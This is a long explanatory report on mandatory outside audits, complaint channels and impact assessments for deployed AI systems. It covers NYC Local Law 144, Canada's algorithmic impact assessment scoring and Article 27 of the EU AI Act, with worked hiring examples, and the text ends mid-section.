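# Mandatory outside audits and public complaint channels for deployed AI systems

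## What outside audits and complaint channels are

An outside audit, or third-party audit, checks an AI system against stated criteria. The auditor neither built the system nor uses it, and reports a finding that other people can rely on. A complaint channel lets an affected person or a member of the public report a harm or a breach to someone with a duty to receive the report. Some governments now require one or both. New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring software, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

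Both arrangements concern deployed AI systems, meaning models or products that people outside the developer's test teams use, or that an organisation uses to judge those people. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system, and the deployer is the one that uses it in its own work, such as an employer that screens applicants with another firm's software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "deploys" slightly more broadly, for any company that makes a system available for use, so a developer that sells access to its own chatbot also counts as deploying it.

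The company that supplies an AI system and the company that uses it can each blame the other when something goes wrong. Job seekers sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it only supplied software and made no hiring decisions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 public disputes over AI, reports that the court rejected that argument but lists the case as unresolved.

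### Where the idea came from

The earliest precursor of the outside audit is the field test for discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed race relations in their own communities. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups needed evidence to persuade people. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large in-person tests, in which testers went looking for a home and compared how they were treated. Later researchers used written applications instead of in-person testers. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, varied the signals of race, and found that Black applicants got markedly fewer callbacks.

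*The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the first similar studies of algorithms to the early 2010s. Many use programs that pose as users, much as the fictional résumés posed as applicants. The great strength of such a test is that it doesn't need the firm's permission, but it covers only what Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" of a process. Of more than 100 hiring studies in one review they cite, 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer.

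Financial auditing supplied a different model, in which a professional reads confidential records and gives an opinion on the company's own statements. Product certification supplied a third, in which a laboratory tests a product against a published standard. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) applied the financial model to AI developers. It argues that developers have fair reasons to keep some information secret, but that those reasons also give them an incentive to evade scrutiny. An auditor with privileged and secure access can check their claims without publishing the secrets.

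### Who does the checking, and what counts as an audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in other industries, describes a convention that classes checks as first-party, second-party or third-party. For example, a hospital group might buy a tool from a software firm to screen job applications. If the firm tests its own tool, that is a first-party check. If the hospital group, as the customer, tests the tool against the terms of the contract or hires someone to do so, that is a second-party check. A third-party check is done by a body outside the sale that is engaged specifically to audit, usually against standards set beforehand.

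Definitions differ on whether an auditor hired by the audited company counts as an outside auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes consultancies under contract to the developer as second-party auditors, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) goes further and calls any auditor with a contract "internal", including those whom large platforms must engage under European law. The broader sense, which includes hired firms, is more practical for reading statutes because legislators often use it. However, an auditor who meets this definition may not be independent. Raji and colleagues warn that where the audited company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and little action is required afterwards, the result may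 be indistinguishable from a first-party audit.

People also use "audit" for neighbouring activities. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, finds audit, evaluation, impact assessment and assurance in use as synonyms, and advises asking what an exercise is for, how wide its questions are and how independent the people asking them are. For the hospital's tool the main terms come apart like this:

| Activity | What it involves | In the hospital's case |
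|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring how a system behaves, by anyone, for any purpose | The software firm measures how often the tool agrees with human recruiters |
| Audit | Checking a system, organisation or claim against stated criteria and reporting a finding | An outside body checks whether older applicants pass at a sufficient rate |
| Certification | Written assurance from an independent body that specific requirements are met | A laboratory certifies that the tool meets a technical standard |
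| Impact assessment | A structured account of likely effects, usually by the would-be user and before use | The hospital writes down whom the tool might harm, and how |

An audit normally includes evaluations and may end in a certificate. ISO, the international standards body, treats certification as one form of conformity assessment, the broader process of showing that something meets its requirements. An auditor has to check claims, so not every outside evaluator is an auditor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes arrangements in which outside specialists design tests mainly to extend a developer's own capacity, rather than to judge its safety claims. This is useful third-party evaluation, but it isn't an audit. "Assurance" is the loosest of these terms. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers it because "audit" suggests an inspection after a failure,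 while the paper proposes continuing and possibly voluntary improvement.

### An audit, link by link

Suppose a 54-year-old bookkeeper applies to the hospital in April and receives a rejection within the hour. She suspects that the tool marks down older people, but her only evidence is her own rejection.

The designers of an audit regime must first decide who has to be audited. They could include every employer that uses a given AI tool, or only those flagged by risk indicators or complaints. Among the 13 audit systems outside AI that Raji and colleagues compared, US authorities inspect all nursing homes but audit clinical trials in response to complaints. Inspectorates with few staff tend to choose whom to audit based on complaints or risk.

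A regulator may send its own inspectors to do the audit, or the hospital may choose and pay a private firm. In every third-party scheme in that survey where the audited organization chose and paid the auditor, the auditor needed accreditation from an official body.

Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor can only send applications to the tool and read the scores. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal parameters and computations. For the bookkeeper's question, the hospital's records of who applied, how old they were and who advanced are more useful than either kind of access.

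The auditor applies the criteria to those records to reach a finding. Suppose 6,000 people under 40 applied last year and 1,800 reached an interview, a rate of 30%. Of 4,000 people aged 40 or over, 720 did, a rate of 18%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, which here is 18/30, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. No applicant could have calculated this ratio. It doesn't prove that the hospital rejected the bookkeeper because of her age, since the hospital also turned away 70% of the younger applicants. For stronger evidence, the auditor could resubmit her application with only the signs of age changed, as in the résumé experiment.

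The audit report may go to the hospital alone, to a regulator or to the public, and it matters a lot who receives it. Raji and colleagues recount that HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope, announced the results through its own public relations channels and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read them. A bad finding may then lead to a deadline for repairs, a fine, a ban on use, or nothing. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies, reviewed the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only some AI audits lead to the changes that auditors want.

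### A complaint, link by link

The bookkeeper writes to the hospital instead of waiting for the next audit. Intake is the first step in handling a complaint, and it can fail before she starts, because organisations seldom disclose that an algorithm took part in a decision. Suppose this hospital does disclose it and provides a complaint form.

The hospital then sorts the complaints. If it forwards each one to the recruiter who handled the vacancy, that recruiter can reread one file but will never see the others. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined a municipal algorithm with a similar arrangement. Departments triaged complaints and passed each one to the caseworker on the case, and according to the documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. The study infers that systematic errors could therefore go unnoticed and uncorrected, but it did not establish that this had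 happened.

An investigator would need the bookkeeper's application, her score and the version of the tool that produced it. Suppose the developer updated the tool in March, and it now misreads a long career break as missing experience. The bookkeeper had spent three years nursing her father. Her complaint wrongly blamed her age, but it was still worth making. The audit of last year's records could not have caught a fault that began in March, and next year's audit may also miss it if the criteria cover age and sex but not career breaks.

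The hospital can offer her an interview as a remedy without changing anything else. Pi and colleagues report that in a dispute over an Arkansas algorithm that allotted hours of home care, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted audits or changes to the whole system. Across their cases, affected people tended to get some remedy when the harm was well documented and traceable to an identifiable decision or organisation. Their sample leans towards disputes that reached the press or the courts, so it provides little evidence about complaints that reached neither.

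*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find a pattern across complaints. The method is to compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone subject to the system. Suppose that people with long career breaks make up 8% of the hospital's applicants and, once there are enough complaints to rule out chance, at least 24% of complainants. The group is then over-represented by at least a factor of β = 3. Some of that may be because its members are more likely to report a harm. Let *b* be the largest factor by which the group's ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio. The group's true risk is then at least β/*b* times the average. If *b* is 1.5, people with long career breaks suffer the harm at least twice as often as applicants in general.

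Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the threshold. The researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for, which a hospital would not. The method also requires the make-up of the whole applicant pool, which the deployer holds and complainants do not, and the value of *b* is an assumption that the reports alone cannot confirm. Some groups also complain less than others. Raji and colleagues cite research in which residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods complained less about street conditions. Even so, auditors can use complaints to decide where to look. In another study Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' performance at later inspections.

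### The case for a mandate and the case against

The case for mandatory audits starts with outsiders' limited access. Brundage and colleagues, surveying checks on the most capable AI systems as of December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers that granted more did so under private contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluations. A buyer who reads a favourable result cannot tell what the company left out. When audits are voluntary, a careful firm also pays for a test that its careless rival skips, while both make the same claims to customers.

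Voluntary certification has worked in other industries. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, to certify their products where customers avoid uncertified ones. This is a serious objection to a mandate for AI systems whose buyers bear the risk. But voluntary certification does not protect people who are judged by a system without being its customers. They did not choose the system, cannot switch to another and may never learn its name, so the case for a mandate is strongest for systems that judge them.

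One argument against mandatory audits is their cost, which rises with the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, expect these costs never to disappear. A harder problem is finding sound methods. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, by the digital rights group CDT (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The industry is also young, and a law can create demand for auditors faster than anyone can train them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British market, and *Going pro*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), describes the work as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

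Audits can also give false reassurance. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", because the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. With AI systems, even a correct finding can become obsolete within days because of an update. Some companies may want the public to overestimate what an audit shows. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes "audit-washing", the use of audits to give an impression of accountability without the substance.

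These objections apply most strongly to a mandate that asks an auditor to declare a system safe, since no settled method supports such a verdict. They apply less to a duty to open the hospital's records, compute a stated ratio and publish it with the date and the tool's version. A duty to receive complaints requires no agreed measurement, but whoever receives them needs the authority to obtain the records and enough staff to read more than one complaint at a time.

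## Impact assessments written before a system is used

An auditor of the hospital's hiring tool needs applications, scores and results, which exist only after the tool has judged people. The hospital would write an impact assessment before it first uses the tool. The idea of impact assessments comes from environmental law.

### The environmental model

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a railway. Some routine actions fall under a "categorical exclusion" and need no study. A shorter document is enough when the effects are unknown or probably not significant.

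Agencies followed much the same steps for a full statement for decades. The agency published a draft that described the project, its likely effects and the alternatives. Anyone could comment, usually for at least 45 days. The agency then published a final statement that responded to the comments before making its decision. Opponents could still sue on the grounds that the agency had overlooked something important. If the court agreed, it could send the matter back for more study and cancel the approval.

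NEPA does not oblige an agency to choose the least harmful option. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) states that the law "does not mandate particular results or substantive outcomes". An agency must assess a railway's effects before approving it, but it may find that the railway would damage a river, publish that finding and approve the railway anyway. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program holds that the process has nonetheless improved many decisions by giving officials information about design and alternatives, though it does not say how many.

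All three branches of the US government have cut this process back. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on an 88-mile railway in Utah, whose opponents wanted the agency to study the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Court held that agencies need not consider separate projects upstream or downstream, and that judges must defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study. It called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie notes in *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* that even when an agency breaks the law, its approval may now stand while it redoes the work.

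The executive branch went further in February 2025, when the Council, a White House office, removed the shared regulations it had maintained for all agencies since 1978. By July, several large departments had adopted new procedures. According to the Harvard programme, these tend to make the draft statement optional, limit public comment and exclude more projects from review. Guidance issued in April 2026 also lets agencies create exclusions without inviting comment. It allows them to cite old studies as evidence that a type of project is harmless, whereas the earlier guidance required them to check those studies' predictions against what happened later.

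Congress has since passed a bill that would add limits on the length of lawsuits and the scope and length of reviews, as Geman (2026) reports in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*. The House sent it to President Trump on 1 December 2026, according to Geman's *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump* (2026).

### How the model moved to computing

The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, used the older form of environmental review, with its draft and comment period, as a model. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, proposed a version for public agencies. An agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system and list the systems it used or planned to acquire. It would assess each system's likely effects on fairness and bias, and explain how outside researchers could study the system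 over time. The public would then comment, before the agency acquired anything new. People who thought the assessment inadequate, or the system harmful, would have a formal way to challenge the agency.

If the hospital were a public agency under this scheme, it would have to announce the screening tool before buying it. A carers' group could ask how the tool scores a three-year career break, and the hospital would have to answer. The group could not have asked about the fault that the March update introduced, so an assessment also needs revising when the system changes.

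Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment where the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The listed triggers include extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which could cover automated screening of job applicants. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. It must seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate", and consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain. It has no duty to publish the result.

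Article 27 of the EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers more than personal data. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess most uses that the Act classes as high-risk because of their purpose, including hiring. Any deployer must do so if it uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital in the EU would therefore have to assess its tool for screening job applicants, while a private retailer using the same software would not.

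The assessment must cover six matters:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the steps to take if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms

The duty applies to the first use of a system. The deployer must update the information if it thinks something has changed. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard form. Under a separate registration duty, public authorities must put a summary of the findings in an EU database, but part of the database is closed to the public for fields such as policing. The deployer does not have to consult anyone. Mishcon de Reya's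 *Article 27* reproduces the Act's recital on consultation, under which deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons for changing the rules. The new start date is 2 December 2027, according to the copy of the regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

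The same amendments let deployers refer to or copy from a data protection assessment instead of writing the same thing twice. *AI Omnibus*, by the European civil society group ECNL, reports that some in industry had wanted to abolish the new rights assessment. ECNL supports the cross-references but opposed letting the data protection assessment replace the rights assessment, because in practice data protection assessments do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively.

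### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire for its impact assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that federal institutions use to make an administrative decision about a client, or to help an official make one. A department must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, to check that the answers match what the developers built. It then publishes the final version in English and French on the government's open data portal. It must also revise the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

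The May 2026 version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 points, and questions about effects on people, the economy and the environment account for up to 52. The rest cover the project (up to 22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

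The mitigation answers add up to at most 77 points, of which 10 are for consultation and 67 for measures such as data quality checks, audit trails, privacy protection and a way to contest decisions. If *R* is the raw impact score and *M* the mitigation score, the current score *S* is:

- *S* = *R*, if *M* is below 80% of 77, which is 61.6
- *S* = 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 61.6 or more

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Level I runs to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%. The main duties in the Directive as it stood in 2024 were these:

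| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
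| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The Secretariat has since amended the Directive, but a 2025 Government of Canada guide still requires peer review at Level II and above, with at least one expert at Levels II and III. Reviewers may be officials from other institutions, academics, civil society researchers or contractors. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. It may instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

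Some duties apply at every level. The department must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor results and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. When it licenses proprietary software, it must secure the government's right to inspect and test the product and to bring in outside auditors. Breaches can lead to any measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate under federal financial law.

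### From score to duties: an example

Suppose a department wants a tool that recommends which applications for a disability benefit to refuse. Its answers score 14 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 4 for the decision, 30 for impact and 26 for data. The raw impact score is 92 out of 169, or 54%. The mitigation score is 60 out of 77, or 78%, just short of the threshold for a deduction, so the tool is rated Level III. One outside expert must review it, a human must make every final decision, staff must take courses and the deputy head must approve the launch.

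If the department improves its audit trail and gains two mitigation points, its mitigation score rises to 62 out of 77, which is above 80%. The current score then falls to 0.85 × 92 = 78.2, or 46% of the maximum, which puts the tool in Level II. The tool still needs a reviewer and a notice to clients, but the Directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the tool. Any raw score from 86 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II in this way.

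Because the score changes so sharply at the threshold, departments have a reason to look for the last few points needed to pass it. They can do so without consulting anyone affected, since the 67 points available for other measures are enough. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it lowers the risk score when a department lacks information.

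The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload record a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. On the 2026 scale these would be 18% and 38% of the maximum. The tool received no deduction and fell into Level I, the lowest level, so it needed no peer review and no notice. The department says officers will recalculate a client's file if the client asks about it. That is a reasonable safeguard, but clients who haven't been told about the tool have little reason to ask.

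### What is known about compliance

There is little evidence on compliance. The assessments on Canada's portal can be counted, but calculating a compliance rate also requires the number of systems that should have been assessed, and a department that fails to assess a system may also fail to report the system. Judging whether an assessment was late requires both its publication date and the date the system went live.

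The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, discusses peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication under the heading "Challenges & Risks". World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that traced the tool's history, found that the Secretariat had changed the scoring and that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress. Scores are therefore difficult to compare over time, and the same raw score may put two systems in different levels if their departments completed the questionnaire in different years.

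Britain kept the GDPR's assessment duty after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator found that many existing assessments lacked the detail the law requires, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. This is the clearest finding on completeness, and it concerns the same kind of software as the hospital's, but the account is second-hand and gives no percentage. The AI Act has no compliance record yet because no deployer has to complete an Article 27 assessment before December 2027.

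### Can outsiders correct a self-assessment?

An obvious objection is that the department that wants a tool also answers the questions about it, and a lower score means fewer duties and a faster launch. Where the Directive requires peer review, the department also selects the reviewer, although the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on the review. Environmental review has the same weakness, which may be getting worse because in February 2025 the Council told agencies to prioritize documents prepared by the project's own sponsor.

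Defenders reply that outsiders can challenge a published assessment. A rival expert or a carers' group can point out what it omits, and an agency that must answer comments has to give reasons. This is a good argument for the 2018 proposal, which included a comment stage and a formal challenge, but a weaker one for the rules that governments adopted. Canada's Directive requires publication but sets no comment period, and an agency can wait until the system is ready to launch before publishing the final version. Clients can challenge a decision about themselves, but the Directive gives them no procedure for challenging the assessment. Under Article 27, the regulator receives the results and the public gets at most a summary. The GDPR does not require publication.

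A comment period may also change nothing. When the Council removed its NEPA regulations, it received about 108,385 submissions, including some 90,123 form letters and about 457 unique comments, and adopted the rule without changes. The dispute was about legal authority rather than a project's effects, so it is weak evidence of how agencies treat technical criticism. But it does show that an agency can be required to read comments without having to act on them. In environmental cases, the pressure on agencies came from the courts, which could cancel an approval, and the Supreme Court has now told judges to use that power more sparingly.

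Publishing an assessment also lets outsiders check its claims, even if the agency does not change its mind. If the hospital had published an assessment stating that its tool ignores gaps in employment, the bookkeeper's rejection would be a reason to doubt that claim, and an auditor could test it. The auditor would still need this year's applications and scores, which did not exist when the hospital wrote the assessment.

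## Audits that compute a fixed statistic: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an auditor calculate each year how a hiring tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law prescribes the calculation, which leaves the auditor little room for judgment and should let outsiders compare results.

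### What an employer must do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". According to the city's official guide, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), such a tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, help an employer make employment decisions, and substantially assist or replace human discretion. Screening counts as an employment decision, so the law covers a tool that only does the initial sorting of applications. It does not cover a tool that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

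An employer that uses such a tool has three duties:

- **Audit.** An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year.
- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary on its website, or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool.
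- **Notice.** Candidates who live in the city must hear at least 10 business days beforehand that the employer uses a tool, and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough.

The notice must also explain how to ask for a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as disability law. Local Law 144 itself gives applicants no right to have a person assess them instead.

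An auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The employer still hires the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product and share it with customers, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

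Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on one violation at the top rate every day. The law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, so employers cannot easily estimate their potential fines. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

### Who decides whether a tool counts

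Most employers do not let software hire people unaided, so the law's reach depends on what "substantially assist" means. The department's rule, as Wright and colleagues reproduce it, gives three alternatives:

- "to rely solely on a simplified output", such as a score or ranking, "with no other factors considered"
- to use that output as one of several criteria, where it "is weighted more than any other criterion in the set"
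- "to use a simplified output to overrule conclusions derived from other factors", including human decisions

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example is in New York City and ranks applicants by the tool's score (40%), a recruiter's reading of the résumé (30%) and a written test (30%). The law applies because the score carries the most weight. If the hospital changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the law stops applying as long as nobody uses the score to overrule the recruiter. The software is the same in both cases, and applicants cannot see the weights.

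The hospital makes this judgment itself, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it. Wright and colleagues would prefer a law covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Basing the rule on the software's purpose would close the gap, but it would also remove the incentive that employers now have to rely less on the software. Losing that incentive seems to me less important than the fact that outsiders cannot currently tell whether an employer relies less on its tool or only says so.

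### The calculation

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from selection rates, as in the hospital example. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had selected three more of the women, their selection rate would have been 24% and their impact ratio 0.80.

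Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, whether 0.8 or any other figure. According to the city's guide, the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit's results. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city laws.

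The ratio also comes without a margin of error. With this many applicants, a tool equally likely to select men and women would still show a gap of nine points or more in either direction about one time in ten by chance. The department has not set a test of statistical significance.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. That share, the scoring rate, takes the place of the selection rate: the impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate. The results can look quite different from those at the cut-off that the employer uses, as in this invented case with the same 300 applicants:

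| Measure | Men (200) | Women (100) | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by a selection tool | 60 (30%) | 21 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Scored above the median | 104 (52%) | 46 (46%) | 0.88 |
| Among the 30 highest scores | 25 (12.5%) | 5 (5%) | 0.40 |

An employer that interviews only the 30 highest scorers would publish the impact ratio of 0.88, even though the ratio for its women applicants at that cutoff is 0.40. Auditors should therefore measure disparities across the whole range of scores, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues argue in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

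### What the ratio leaves out

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. The bookkeeper's hospital had an impact ratio of 0.6 for applicants aged 40 or over, and a complete and honest audit under Local Law 144 would not have included it. Research that Gerchick and colleagues cite attributes the short list partly to industry lobbying while the city was writing its rules. Age would be easy enough to add, but disability would be harder because many applicants do not disclose theirs, and a video interview tool that marks down deaf people may treat wheelchair users fairly.

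The ratio also does not measure validity, which is whether the score predicts how well someone would do the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend towards a ratio of 1 for every large group, so its audit would look excellent. Validity matters in discrimination cases because an employer may be able to justify a low ratio by showing that the tool measures something the job requires.

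An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 300 applicants could omit a group of five. The rule is sound because one person more or less would greatly change such a small group's ratio. In practice, it mostly excludes Native American, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander applicants. The reports that Wright and colleagues collected omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule.

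Finally, the figures may describe other companies' applicants. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose the employer with the 0.70 ratio pools its 300 applicants with 29,700 from other employers, which selected 30% of each sex. Two-thirds of those 29,700 applicants are men. The pooled rates are 30% for men and 29.91% for women, so the employer can publish a ratio of 1.00, rounded to two places.

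### How many employers publish anything

Wright and colleagues tested the law from an applicant's position, four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search a random sample of employers, drawn mostly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles and recording anything that might be an audit report or a notice. The researchers then removed false positives and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

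Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The rates were similar among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Students often ran out of time, and fewer than a third of the documents they identified as audit reports actually were.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. They may have used no such tool, decided that theirs fell outside the definition, been waiting for an auditor, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. Some may have posted a report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot establish that any other employer does not. Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it had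 stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also didn't apply for any of the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants, and the count of notices is probably too low. The count of audit reports is less likely to have this problem, because the law requires employers to post those online.

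Employers have a reason not to publish a bad result, since a ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff or a federal investigator, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool. Published results are therefore a poor guide to the tools in use, although this evidence does not prove that employers hide bad audits.

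### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of them at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent more than a year searching for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. The law requires a new audit each year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the earlier report with the new one at the same web address.

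In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. In about two-fifths of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool had favoured white applicants over a group of non-white applicants, with a ratio below 0.8. The rest showed no clear direction.

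Auditors also calculated the ratios inconsistently. The group with the highest rate should have a ratio of 1 and every other group a lower one, but 54% of audits reported at least one ratio above 1 because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real applicants. One of these audits generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its ratios do not measure how the tool treats different groups. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted reports on HireVue software that appeared to share results from the same underlying analysis, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted each report.

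The most damaging gap is missing data on applicants' race and sex. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not stated one or the other, and in several audits they were the majority. The city forbids auditors to infer the missing details, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change each result. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants have missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

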